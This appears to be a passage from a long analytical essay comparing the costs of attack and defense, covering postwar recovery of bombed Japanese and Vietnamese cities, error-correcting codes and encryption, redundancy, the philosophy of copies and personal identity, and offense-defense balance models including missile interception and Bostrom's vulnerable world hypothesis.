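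Some values make their holders easier to hurt. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider views that cap the total value of the good things humanity brings about and separately cap the total disvalue of the bad things. A vast, happy civilization would be close to the cap on goods, so doubling its size would add almost nothing. Its few bads would be far below their cap, so each additional one would count almost in full. Using a tiny share of resources to create suffering could then cancel most of what the rest achieved. Someone threatening a victim who holds such a view would do better to threaten to create suffering than to attack anything the victim had built.

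### Meddling with a complex society

Societies are more complex than any space shuttle, and people often change them without knowing how they work. *In Praise of Passivity* (Huemer 2012) argues that such changes usually do harm. Huemer compares voters, activists and political leaders to medieval doctors. The human body is so complex, he writes, that almost any major intervention harms the patient unless the doctor precisely understands the body and the disease. He thinks nobody understands society that well. Political actors often don't know the basic facts relevant to a policy, even experts predict badly, and most individuals have little incentive to learn more. He therefore often advises people to stop trying to solve society's problems.

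Econlib (2014) argues that this is not a defense of the status quo, because trying to solve society's problems *is* the status quo. That is a fair answer, but it creates a difficulty for Huemer, because stopping everything at once would be another large intervention with unpredictable effects.

Even if Huemer is right that random interference with a society is "more likely to harm than to help," the harm may be small, so an attacker could not count on wrecking a society this way. Societies, unlike a watch with a bent gear, can also adapt. If a bad law makes wheat scarce, bakers look for other flour, families eat rice, and voters may eventually get rid of the law. Bodies adapt too, which is why many patients survived medieval medicine. But people can respond to a problem only if they notice it and are free to act, and a harmful policy can last for generations if few voters trace the harm back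 to it.

Huemer's point about ignorance also applies to attackers. If experts can't predict what a reform will do, they will struggle to identify the one factory that a country can't do without. In 1943 American planners thought the German ball-bearing industry was such a weak point, and the bombers that attacked it suffered heavy losses. German manufacturers drew on their stocks and redesigned equipment to use fewer bearings. After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production.

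### Cities after bombing

Most bombing in the Second World War was less selective and destroyed many parts of a city at once. A city that needed all its parts, as the shuttle did, should not have survived this. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), by the economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein, examines what happened in Japan. American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities, destroying about 2.2 million buildings, almost half of those in the cities, and killing some 300,000 people. Other cities, including Kyoto, were left nearly intact.

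Davis and Weinstein used population figures for about 300 cities to see whether those that shrank most between 1940 and 1947 grew fastest afterward. Since cities can shrink for reasons unrelated to war, they used only the part of the change that deaths and destroyed buildings per head could predict, and they controlled for government spending on reconstruction. Their regression coefficient would be zero if none of the lost population came back and minus one if all of it did. Their estimate was close to minus one. The typical city regained its former size relative to other cities within about 15 years, and even Hiroshima was back on its prewar trend by around 1975. In a second study, published in 2008, they found that cities usually recovered their particular prewar industries too.

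Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland did something similar for a much poorer country in *The Long-Run Impact of Bombing Vietnam* (2011). The United States dropped about three times the weight of bombs in the Vietnam War that it had dropped in the Second World War. Miguel and Roland matched American bombing records with later data on 584 Vietnamese districts. Because the military may have bombed places that were already unusual, perhaps unusually poor, they also used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the border between North and South Vietnam. Diplomats had chosen that line in 1954, and the heaviest bombing later fell near it, so distance from the line predicts how heavily a district was bombed but should have little to do with how rich it would otherwise have become. Miguel and Roland found no lasting harm to poverty rates, consumption, infrastructure, literacy or population density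 up to 2002.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a city or district stops working forever when enough of its parts are destroyed, but weaker evidence that bombing did little economic damage. Both studies compare more heavily bombed places with less heavily bombed places in the same country. If a war made every district 20 percent poorer, this comparison would miss the whole loss. Recovery also used resources from elsewhere. Miguel and Roland found some signs that the Vietnamese government had invested more in heavily bombed areas after the war, so taxpayers in less damaged districts may have paid for much of the recovery.

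### What an attacker would have to destroy

The bombing of the Japanese cities left intact much that a city needs. Most inhabitants survived, many by fleeing to the countryside, and they could return with their skills, such as knowing how to build factories. Families and firms could still claim the land they had owned. The harbors, rivers and flat ground that had made these places good sites for cities were still there.

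Steven Brakman, Harry Garretsen and Marc Schramm (2004) found that bombed cities in West Germany tended to recover their size relative to other cities, but found no such tendency in East Germany. They think the different economic systems are the most likely explanation. This fits the idea that secure property helps a city recover, although the Soviets also removed many factories from East Germany and many people left for the West.

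*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Fabian Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of losing scientists and losing buildings on German university departments. The Nazi government dismissed scientists from some departments, mostly because they were Jewish, and Allied bombs destroyed the buildings and laboratories of some. Before 1945, losing a tenth of its scientists reduced a department's output about four times as much as losing a tenth of its facilities. Departments soon made up for the lost buildings, but the dismissals reduced output for decades.

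An attacker who wants to prevent recovery therefore has to do much more than break a part that the city needs today. He might kill or drive out most of the people who know how to rebuild, or make the site unusable. Or he could attack again whenever the owners finish their repairs, but then A has to include every attack. If a power station takes a month to repair, keeping it shut for ten years requires about 120 successful attacks, and the owners will learn from each one.

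Human values exist physically in human brains, and Yudkowsky argues that if they were destroyed there, they would not return, because nobody would be left who wanted them back. This would prevent recovery even if every building and machine survived. But an attacker would have to change or kill nearly everyone who held those values, so this is a poor example of destroying a whole by breaking one small part.

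We don't know how much a society can lose and still recover. Japan and Vietnam both kept most of their people, and both could eventually trade with countries that the bombs had not hit. A civilization that lost nine tenths of its population, or one that relied on a few specialists for some essential skill, might never rebuild, and neither study includes a case like that.

These studies' measures of recovery, even complete recovery, don't account for the dead. If bombs kill 50,000 people and 50,000 others later move in, the city's population returns to its earlier level, but L still includes every death. A government that fully expected its capital to be thriving again in 15 years might still concede a great deal to save the people living there now.

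## Copies, codes and ciphers as cheap defenses

Much of what the bombed cities needed in order to recover was knowledge, such as how to build a factory, and so many people had it that no single strike could remove it. Owners can deliberately protect anything they value as information in a similar way, by copying, encoding and encrypting it. This may take very little effort compared with the work it makes for an attacker, and it is the strongest case that defense can be far cheaper than attack.

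Keeping spare parts works much better against accidents than against attackers. A machine that needs all of its 1,000 parts, each with a one percent chance of failing in a storm, almost never survives the storm. If there are three copies of every part, any one of which is enough, and the copies fail independently, then all three copies of a given part fail with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. The machine then survives with probability 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.999.

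Keeping three copies of each of 1,000 parts means buying 2,000 extra parts. An attacker who knows where the three copies of one part are needs only three hits to destroy them, two more than if there were no extra copies. If a part costs as much to break as to make, the owner spends 1,000 times as much on the extra parts as the attacker spends on the extra hits.

### Hiding whole copies

The owner does much better with whole copies in secret places. Suppose she hides m copies among S places that look alike from outside. An attacker who searches in random order will go through

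m(S + 1)/(m + 1)

places, on average, before he reaches the last copy. With 10,000 places, that is about 5,000 for one copy, 7,500 for three and 9,100 for ten. If he stops halfway, he has found all ten copies with a probability of only about one in a thousand, and every further copy would halve that chance. Unless he knows how many copies there are, he can't tell when he has finished.

The town librarian's ten sets of films cost her 20. If she hides them among 10,000 cellars and each cellar costs an attacker 1 to search, destroying all ten sets costs about 9,100. The cellars cost her nothing because the town already has them. An owner who had to dig her own cellars would lose most of this advantage.

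Hiding has two weaknesses. Somebody must remember where the copies are, and if a clerk sells the list, the attacker again needs only ten break-ins to destroy them all. Extra copies also help a spy, who needs to find only one. He would search about 900 cellars on average if there were ten copies, compared with about 5,000 for a single copy.

### Codes that correct errors

Whole copies are also a wasteful kind of redundancy. If up to r copies of a text may contain errors in the same place, a reader who goes by majority vote needs 2r + 1 copies. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, proved that it is possible to make errors extremely rare without adding redundancy forever.

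He treated noise as a matter of chance. Suppose each stored bit independently flips with probability p. The channel's capacity, which is the largest share of the stored bits that can carry the message, is

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Some code can make the chance of error as small as the user likes at any transmission rate below the channel's capacity, C, but no code can do so at rates above it. Shannon proved that good codes exist without constructing them. He showed that the average error over a large collection of randomly chosen codes is tiny, so at least one of them must be good. Engineers have since found practical codes that come close to the limit.

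If one bit in a hundred flips, C is about 0.919. The library's 80 billion bits would then need a little over 87 billion bits of storage. Three plain copies would take 240 billion, and a majority vote among them would still leave about 24 million bits wrong.

A small code that Shannon credits to Richard Hamming shows how the correction works. It stores four message bits in a block of seven, X₁ to X₇. The message goes into X₃, X₅, X₆ and X₇, and the writer chooses the other three so that each of these sums is even:

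- X₄ + X₅ + X₆ + X₇
- X₂ + X₃ + X₆ + X₇
- X₁ + X₃ + X₅ + X₇

For the message 1011, the block is 0110011. Suppose damage flips the sixth bit, giving 0110001. The reader recomputes the three sums, writing 1 for odd and 0 for even. She gets 110, which is six in binary, so she knows the sixth bit is wrong and flips it back.

If the fifth bit flips as well, the sums give 0, 1, 1, which points to bit three. The reader then flips bit three, which was right, leaving three of the four message bits wrong. When each bit has a one percent chance of flipping, two or more flips occur in about one block in 490. An attacker can cause a wrong correction every time by flipping two bits.

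### When an adversary chooses the errors

Shannon's guarantee therefore doesn't cover an attacker who chooses which bits to change. A code can correct any t or fewer changes he makes if and only if every two of its codewords, the blocks it allows, differ in at least 2t + 1 places. If two codewords differed in only 2t places, he could change one of them in t of those places and leave a block equally close to both. Codewords in Hamming's code differ in at least three places, so it can correct any single error but no more.

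Satisfying this condition takes a lot of extra storage. Guruswami and Smith (2010), in *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels*, note that once an adversary can flip a quarter of the bits, the share of storage that can carry the message falls to zero as the blocks get longer. If a quarter of the bits flip at random, that share is still about 0.19, and it stays above zero until half of them flip. *Exponential decay of intersection volume with applications on list-decodability* (2021) likewise states that one can correct twice as many errors when they are random.

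A shared secret removes most of the adversary's advantage. Guruswami and Smith describe a method in which the writer shuffles the bits into a secret order and adds a secret random string. An attacker who doesn't know the order can still flip as many bits as before, but he can't target particular ones, so his errors do about as much harm as random noise. Rates near Shannon's limit then become possible again. If the attacker's computing power is limited, the secret can also be short, because a short random seed can generate a much longer string that he can't tell from a random one.

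Burning a record is also a weaker attack than forging it, because the owner can see what is missing. Suppose the librarian cuts her text into ten pieces and uses a Reed–Solomon code, a common error-correcting code, to compute 30 pieces of the same size. Any ten of the 30 can recover the text, and she stores each in a different town. Together they take up as much film as three whole copies, but an arsonist must burn 21 sites instead of three to destroy the text.

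A forger could defeat the same code by secretly altering 11 pieces. According to *Explicit Codes Achieving List Decoding Capacity*, any code whose message makes up a share R of its symbols can correct errors in at most a fraction (1 − R)/2 of them. Here R is one third, so the librarian can correct errors in at most ten of the 30 pieces. A reader who accepts a short list of candidate texts can in principle tolerate up to twice as many errors, but must then identify the true text some other way. If the librarian also keeps a short digital fingerprint of every piece in a safe place, she can throw out altered pieces as if they had burned, so the forger has to alter 21 too.

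Some attackers can choose where to do damage but not what it leaves behind. *Unique Decoding of Reed-Solomon and Related Codes for Semi-Adversarial Errors* (2025) models this with an adversary who chooses the locations of errors, where random symbols then appear. Codes can correct nearly as many errors of this kind as the channel's capacity allows, so it is much easier to protect records from someone who scrambles them with a magnet than from a careful forger.

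### Machines built from unreliable parts

An archive only has to survive, but many valued things also have to do something. von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that appeared in print in 1956, asked how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. His simplest method is to run three identical machines and feed their results into a component that takes a majority vote. If each machine errs with probability η and the voting component with probability ε, and all errors are independent, the result is wrong with probability

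η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Voting removes most of the machines' errors when ε is small, but when ε is one sixth or more, repeated voting moves the results toward an even chance of being right or wrong.

His full version of this method triples the number of parts for every further step in a calculation, so 160 steps would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many. He therefore turned to a design in which a bundle of N wires carries each signal. The signal means yes if at least 93 percent of the wires are active and no if at most 7 percent are. Extra components along the way correct a bundle that has drifted by pushing it closer to having all or none of its wires active. With parts that fail once in 200 operations, he estimated that the probability of a wrong signal is about 0.03 when N is 1,000 and about 10⁻¹⁰ when N is 10,000.

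For a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes to run eight hours between errors, N had to be about 14,000. Making N a quarter larger would make the machine 1,600 times as reliable. Von Neumann called such redundancy impractical for the technology of his day, so defending a working machine with copies can cost thousands of times as much as building an undefended one. But the cost per component rises slowly with the machine's size. Gacs and Reif (1988) state that von Neumann's method replaces a circuit of n perfect components with one whose size is proportional to n log n. Going from a thousand components to a million therefore only doubles the redundancy per component.

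An attacker might try to raise the failure rate of all the parts at once. In von Neumann's bundled design, if components fail more than about 1.07 percent of the time, the risk of malfunction stays above a fixed level however large the bundles are. Slightly more than doubling the error rate of von Neumann's parts, perhaps by overheating the room, would therefore defeat the design.

### What one more key bit costs

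Encryption is the clearest example of a cheap defense. A cipher makes a text look random to anyone without the key, a secret string of bits. An attacker with no better method must try keys one by one. A key of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values, and the attacker will try half of them on average. Each additional bit doubles the attacker's work but adds almost none for the user.

In AES, a widely used cipher, lengthening the key from 128 to 256 bits increases the number of scrambling rounds from ten to 14. The user does about 40 percent more work, while the attacker's search for the key becomes 3.4 × 10³⁸ times as long, a far greater advantage to the defender than any wall or guard provides.

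Better technology doesn't make the search feasible, just as it couldn't recover the dead composer's order of cards. Even at Landauer's minimum energy for one bit per attempt, trying all 2²⁵⁶ keys would take more than a billion times as much energy as trying every order of the deck. An advanced civilization might use the energy of many suns and run its computers colder, but *Universal security measures for crypto primitives* (grarpamp, 2013), a post to a cryptography mailing list, quotes an informal estimate that fundamental limits allow only about 3 × 10⁹⁴ bit flips. A 400-bit key, which fits in 50 bytes, has far more possible values than that, about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. If the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion, 40 more bits would make up for it. A quantum computer could cut the number of steps to roughly its square root, but doubling the key's length would cancel that.

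Spreading copies of the films over ten towns made the library's texts hard to destroy but easy to steal. The librarian can afford to encrypt the films as well, so that a spy who breaks into a store gets only a box of meaningless dots.

All this assumes that the attacker can do no better than try keys. Nobody has proved this for any cipher in everyday use, but there is good evidence for it, because many clever people have failed to find quick solutions to the problems these ciphers rest on. Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul warn in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* that "a single bright idea" can show a system to be much weaker than people expected. Large quantum computers would break some public-key systems, including RSA, with a method far faster than trying keys. The one-time pad does have a proof of security. If its key is random, as long as the message and never reused, the encrypted text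 reveals nothing about the message except its length. But the owner then has to protect a key as long as the original text.

Mistakes in building a system can also make a good cipher ineffective. Lenstra and Verheul describe a system that split a 14-character password into two halves and handled them separately. If each character is one of 26 letters, the whole password has 6.5 × 10¹⁹ possibilities, but an attacker who can work on each half separately has only about 16 billion to try. According to the website *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, its suggested lengths do not account for algorithmic attacks or hardware flaws.

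Even a perfect cipher can't stop someone from burning encrypted film, and an attacker who wants to know what is on it can bribe or torture someone who holds the key. Encryption also adds a weak point, because destroying every copy of the key makes every copy of the data useless. Ransomware gangs exploit this by encrypting their victims' files and selling them the key. To protect a key, its owner can divide it into five shares so that any three recover it and any two reveal nothing. An attacker must then find three shares to either steal the key or destroy it.

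### When copies fail together

The figure of 0.999 for the machine with three copies of each part is correct only if the copies fail independently. If each part also has one chance in a thousand of containing a design flaw that ruins all its copies together, the machine survives with probability 0.37, and a hundred copies of each part would do no better. Attackers look for shared flaws like this, and if every copy of a record is on the same kind of computer, one software flaw may give them access to every copy.

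Von Neumann saw a version of the problem in his own design. He had assumed a constant chance of failure for every component, whatever had happened before, and called this "an unrealistic assumption". Errors can also feed back into a machine and make it repeat them. His remedy was to keep shuffling the wires in each bundle so that errors would not build up in the same places.

Backups can spread damage too. If a system copies a librarian's master text to ten towns every night, a forger who changes the master has changed all eleven copies by morning. The librarian can keep old versions, but if she discards them after 90 days, she can't use them to undo a forgery that goes unnoticed for longer. Records that nobody can alter or delete from a distance are harder to corrupt, though somebody still has to check them. Gacs and Reif point out that stored information decays and needs active maintenance.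 Suppose each of three copies has a one percent chance of failing in any year. The chance of losing all three within a century is about one in 10,000 if the owner replaces failed copies every year, and about one in four if nobody checks them.

Keeping copies in agreement is easy for an old manuscript but hard for anything that changes, such as a bank's ledger. When the connection between two copies of the ledger breaks, the bank must either stop taking payments or let the copies differ. If an attacker may control some copies and make them send different messages to different partners, the remaining copies must be a large majority. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease showed in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that withstanding f compromised copies takes at least 3f + 1 copies in total, unless they can sign their messages in a way nobody can forge. Distance also adds delay,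 since copies a light-year apart need at least a year to agree on a change.

### Things that a copy may not replace

Films save the words in the library's manuscripts but not the manuscripts themselves. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought this kind of loss matters. His *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends a bias toward keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something of greater value. He describes two ways of valuing a thing beyond the amount of value it contains. A person may value it as the particular thing it is, as a scholar might value this manuscript and not just any equally fine one. Or she may value it for its special relation to her, as she might value a prayer book her grandmother wore out. He adds briefly that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything.

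If Cohen is right, even a perfect replica leaves a loss, so L is higher than the cost of restoring the text. However, according to the review of his essay collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the bias is not absolute. It gives the town a reason to concede something, but not everything, to an arsonist to save the originals.

One can object that love for particular things shows only how people's attachments work, not that the things deserve special treatment. Cohen starts from his attachment to All Souls College, Oxford, and Zeteo (2014) finds the essay plausible where it draws on that sentiment but less successful where it turns to academic categories. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, looks for a better foundation. He argues that explanations based on a thing's existence, or on people's attitudes to it, have problems. He prefers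 "object-affecting conservatism", roughly the view that destroying a painting is bad for that painting, whereas failing to paint a better one is not bad for any painting.

Whether philosophers can justify grief over lost manuscripts matters less when the manuscripts are under threat. If the townspeople would grieve for them, an arsonist can use the threat of burning them as leverage.

A person is the hardest case for copying as a defense. Suppose someone could record everything in a brain and later build a new body and brain from the record. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discussed a similar case, in which a machine scans a traveler on Earth, destroys her body and makes an exact replica on Mars. He thought the traveler loses nothing important, because what matters in survival is the continuity of memory, intention and character, and the replica has all of this. Others think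 she dies and somebody very like her begins to live.

Bernard Williams had raised a problem for the view that such a copy is the original person. A process that can make one copy can make two, and the two copies can't both be the traveler, because they are different people. Parfit accepted this but concluded that identity is not what matters. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 40 percent accepted or leaned toward the view that the traveler dies, and about 35 percent that she survives.

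A victim who agrees with Parfit and made a backup this morning stands to lose a day's memories and to suffer whatever pain her death involves, so a threat to kill her has much less force than it would against someone who thinks the copy is a stranger. But a backup can also be taken hostage. A thief could bring the copy to life and mistreat it, which would be terrible whether or not the copy is the same person. Encrypting the backups would help only as long as nobody gave up the key, and each extra backup kept as insurance against murder would also have to be guarded against theft.

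## The offense-defense balance and what it measures

Scholars of international relations have long asked whether attacking land, cities and armies costs less than defending them, and they call this relationship the offense-defense balance. Most of them use the term to mean how difficult conquest is, so their findings are a poor guide to how difficult destruction is.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the problem that most later writers start from. A householder can put bars on her windows without threatening her neighbors, but much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony. Because of this security dilemma, two states that want only to keep what they have may still arm against each other.

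The dilemma is milder where defending is easier than attacking, since a state that can survive a surprise attack can wait and see. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could ignore small upheavals on the Continent, while Austria, with strong neighbors on several sides, claimed a right to interfere in other countries before trouble reached it. The dilemma is also milder when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, because a peaceful state can then protect itself without frightening its neighbors.

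Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, sums up Jervis's claim that states compete harder for security when attacking gets cheaper and more effective. Scholars disagree about this claim. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Fearon argued that easy conquest on land may make the results of war less predictable, which could deter cautious leaders. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they then pay for large armies to deter each other, and any war that breaks out is large too. If attack has a very large advantage, wars are more likely but smaller and quicker.

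### The price of taking land

In a widely used definition from *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998), the balance is the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1.

That figure is an average over everything the two sides have spent, while the exchange ratio concerns only the next unit of spending and can be very different. A defender may have spent a fortune on a wall that still has one gap. The wall hardly slows anyone down until he closes the gap, so the last few stones add more protection than all the earlier ones.

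The political scientist Van Evera thinks conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he calls a world "offense-dominant" when conquest is easier than usual. If the term instead meant that attackers win at equal spending, hardly any period of history would be offense-dominant for capture.

None of this measures what it costs to wreck a country. An attacker who only wants to destroy a province doesn't have to hold it or keep it usable, and with some weapons he doesn't have to beat the troops defending it.

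### Hurting without winning

The economist Thomas Schelling made this distinction central to the theory of threats in his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). In the preface, quoted in Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026), he begins with the saying that destroying is easier than creating. He writes that any young delinquent with a box of matches needs only an hour to burn down a house that took years of labor to build. He adds that a country can destroy more with $20 billion of nuclear arms than it can create with $20 billion of foreign investment. Both examples compare the attack cost, A, with the building cost, B.

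In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the book's first chapter, Schelling separates brute force from the power to hurt. Brute force takes or holds something whatever the other side wants. Hurting people gains nothing directly, but they may do a great deal to avoid it, so the ability to hurt them gives bargaining power. A larger army reduces what an enemy's army can take, but being able to hurt the enemy back does not lessen one's own pain.

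For most of history, an attacker had to defeat the defending army before he could burn towns and enslave their people. Schelling calls military victory "the price of admission." Destroying a well-defended city therefore took much of the effort needed to capture it. Raids on undefended villages were one exception. By the Second World War, Germany's V-2 rockets could fly over the armies to reach London, but they carried too little explosive to decide the war.

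Nuclear weapons on long-range missiles meant that a country could be very hard to capture but fairly easy to wreck. Schelling observed that nobody doubted the Soviet Union might destroy people and buildings in Hawaii, New York or Chicago, even though nobody believed it could take those places. He thought nuclear weapons were new because they could kill a population quickly and while its army was still undefeated, not because of how many people they could kill. By August 1945 Japan was defenseless, and the United States could have killed its population with ordinary weapons, or even with ice picks, given enough time and persistence.

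Some strategists nevertheless say that nuclear weapons favor the defense. Jervis argues that states can also be secure through mutual deterrence, in which neither side can protect itself from the other. A country that can destroy an invader's cities is dangerous to invade, so cheap destruction can deter conquest. It is therefore fair to say that nuclear weapons favor the defense if this means they make territory harder to capture. But deterrence doesn't physically stop an attack, as Schelling notes, and it gives little protection against an attacker with nothing to lose.

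### How many interceptors it takes

A country can also try to shoot the missiles down. Suppose an interceptor destroys an incoming missile with probability 0.8, and each interceptor's success is independent of the others'. If the defender fires n interceptors at a missile, it gets through with probability

(1 − 0.8)ⁿ = 0.2ⁿ

If a defender fires two interceptors at each missile, 4 percent of the missiles get through. With three, 0.8 percent get through, so a defender who wants to let through at most 1 percent needs three interceptors per missile.

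When the missiles carry nuclear warheads, a city's inhabitants care more about whether any get through than about what percentage do. If 100 missiles are coming and the defender fires three interceptors at each, 0.8 missiles get through on average, and the chance that at least one does is about 55 percent. Keeping the average to 0.1 or less takes five interceptors per missile, since with four the average is 0.16 and with five it is 0.032. Assuming for simplicity that an interceptor costs as much as a missile, the defender has to spend three to five times as much as the attacker.

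The defender's disadvantage grows with the size of the attack. To keep the average number of missiles that get through at 0.1 or less, he needs six interceptors per missile against 1,000 missiles and eight against 10,000. Suppose he has five interceptors for each of 100 missiles and the attacker builds one more missile. The defender must then add between five and six interceptors to keep that average from rising, so the exchange ratio is a little under 0.2.

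Better interceptors reduce the number a defender needs, but if an interceptor costs as much as a missile, he still spends more than the attacker. If each interceptor works with probability 0.95, he needs two per missile to let no more than 1 percent through, and three if, out of 100 missiles, fewer than 0.1 are to get through on average. If each works with probability 0.5, he needs seven per missile for the first target and ten for the second. Like extra copies, interceptors can fail together. If a missile has a 1 in 50 chance of evading the defender's only radar, and therefore every interceptor, an average of at least 2 percent will get through however many interceptors he buys.

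### What can favor the defender

The simplest remedy is a cheaper interceptor. A defender who needs five interceptors to stop each missile spends less than the attacker if an interceptor costs less than a fifth as much as a missile.

The defender also uses fewer interceptors if he has time to see whether one has hit before he fires the next. He still allows up to five shots at each missile, but he fires a second only if the first misses, so he uses 1.25 on average instead of five. The same share of missiles still gets through. If an interceptor and a missile cost the same, he spends only about a quarter more than the attacker, plus the cost of a reserve in case of bad luck. But he has enough time only if he gets early warning or the missiles are slow.

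Decoys can help even more if the defender uses them. Suppose a missile costs 1 and the defender has ten mobile launchers. He adds 90 dummies at 0.05 each, for a total of 4.5. An attacker who can't tell dummies from launchers must now send 100 missiles instead of ten to be sure of hitting every launcher. He has to spend an extra 90 to cancel the 4.5 spent on dummies, an exchange ratio of 20. However, attackers can use decoys too. If every warhead arrives with nine balloons that look just like it, a defender who needs five interceptors per object has to fire 50 to stop one warhead.

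Attack is also expensive when a country's wealth is spread across many low-value targets. Suppose it consists of 1,000 small workshops, each worth 0.3 and too far apart for one missile to hit two. Destroying them all costs the attacker 1,000, while the owners lose 300, so the owners may not need interceptors.

If the targets are interchangeable, the defender can protect a secret selection of them. Suppose a country has 1,000 missile launchers, and only 100 have to survive to make retaliation certain enough. The attacker sends one missile at each. The defender secretly picks 105 launchers and fires three interceptors at every missile heading for one of them, using 315 interceptors. About 104 of the chosen launchers survive. To send a second missile at every launcher, the attacker must add 1,000 missiles, while the defender can add another 315 interceptors and keep about 103 launchers. The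 exchange ratio is above 3, even though the interceptors are no better or cheaper than before. A government could protect its cities this way only by choosing which ones to leave undefended.

The same missiles and interceptors can favor either side, depending on the target. The attacker has the advantage against a single city that must not be hit even once, but the defender may have it when protecting a large stock of replaceable things.

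### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens when attacker and defender both increase their spending. An absolute ratio such as 3 to 1 implies that if $3 million just beats $1 million, $6 million just beats $2 million. They think this is often false, because the balance can depend on how much the defender invests. They model a conflict using a contest success function, which gives the success an attacker can expect from any pair of investments. Success can mean land taken, missiles that hit or anything else that comes in degrees. They then look at how two things change as both sides spend more: the attacker's success at a fixed spending ratio, and the ratio he needs for a fixed amount of success.

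The first model describes a ground invasion. The attacker can strike at any of N points along a front. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so he spreads his forces evenly. Only so many troops can usefully fight at one point, and the attacker fills as many points as he can to that limit. He loses B soldiers for each defender at a point, so he needs more than B times the defender's strength there to break through. Any attackers left after those losses get through.

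They illustrate the model with ten points and B equal to 2. If the most that fits at one point is one division, the formula gives these results:

| Defender's divisions | Divisions that get through if the attacker has the same number | Divisions the attacker needs to get one through | Attacker's force divided by defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.93 |
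| 4 | 0.8 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 4.5 | 0.4 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0 | no number is enough | none |

With one division on each side, the defender can put only a tenth of a division at each point. The attacker sends his whole division to one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. At two or three divisions each, he does better because he can break through in more places. But at five divisions each, the defender has half a division at every point, and since the attacker can't fit more than one division at any point, he can't break through. As both forces grow equally, the advantage passes from the attacker to the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this OD-scaling, for offensive and then defensive.

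They mention a much more detailed model, by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, that predicts the same pattern, and discuss two episodes from the Second World War. France did not extend the Maginot Line's fortifications along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and the German army exploited the gap in 1940. If both sides had had twice the resources, France might have closed it. In 1944, the Allies kept the Germans uncertain about where they would land, so the defenders had to spread out. Even then the landings were difficult, and the Allied troops were so numerous that they got in one another's way on Sword Beach, one of the five landing beaches. If both sides had had far larger forces, the Germans could have covered every plausible beach more easily. These examples illustrate the mechanism but do not test it, since nobody can rerun either campaign with larger armies.

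Their second model concerns flaws in software. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker has found and the software's makers and users have not. Suppose a program has ten flaws and each side finds some at random. If each finds one, the attacker's will probably be different from the defender's, so he has 0.9 zero-days on average. If each finds five, he has 2.5. If each finds nine, he has 0.9 again, and if each finds all ten, he has none.

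The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that defenders gain little by finding flaws, because attackers are unlikely to have found the same ones. In this model, his argument holds when both sides search only a little, but Garfinkel and Dafoe show that it fails once defenders find most of the flaws. They treat better automated tools as an increase in both sides' effort, so such tools might help attackers at first and defenders later. If the tools also lead both sides to the same flaws, that favors the defender from the start. However, the model leaves out new flaws, and defenders who find flaws more slowly than programmers add them will never find them all.

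The reversal has the same cause in both models. A defender who fully covers a point, or patches a flaw, wins there. While the defender's coverage is thin, higher spending lets the attacker exploit more gaps. But if the number of places to attack is limited, the defender eventually covers them all as spending keeps rising, and the attacker has no gaps left to exploit.

Garfinkel and Dafoe do not expect this reversal when missiles attack a warship that relies on interceptors. Under their general formula, which includes the one above for 100 missiles as a special case, multiplying both sides' stocks by ten multiplies the expected number of hits by ten. With 1,000 missiles and 5,000 interceptors, about 0.32 missiles get through on average, compared with 0.032 for 100 missiles and 500 interceptors. Enough interceptors to fill the sky would stop every missile, but they would probably collide or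 destroy one another first. Defensive drones might do better because they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe think a reversal is plausible with drones but far from certain.

This limits what we can infer about destruction. The invasion model measures how much of an army gets into a country, which matters mainly for capture, while the missile model deals with destroying a target. Spending more on defense may make a civilization very hard to conquer without making it any harder to damage.

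### One attacker or a great many

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a world in which no amount of ordinary defense spending would be enough. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which can only be made in large facilities. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered an easy way to release the same energy, perhaps by sending an electric current through a metal object placed between two sheets of glass. Anyone could then have made a weapon in a kitchen that could destroy a city. Some people would have used one out of hatred or madness, or to extort others, and he doubts that civilization would have survived in anything like its present form.

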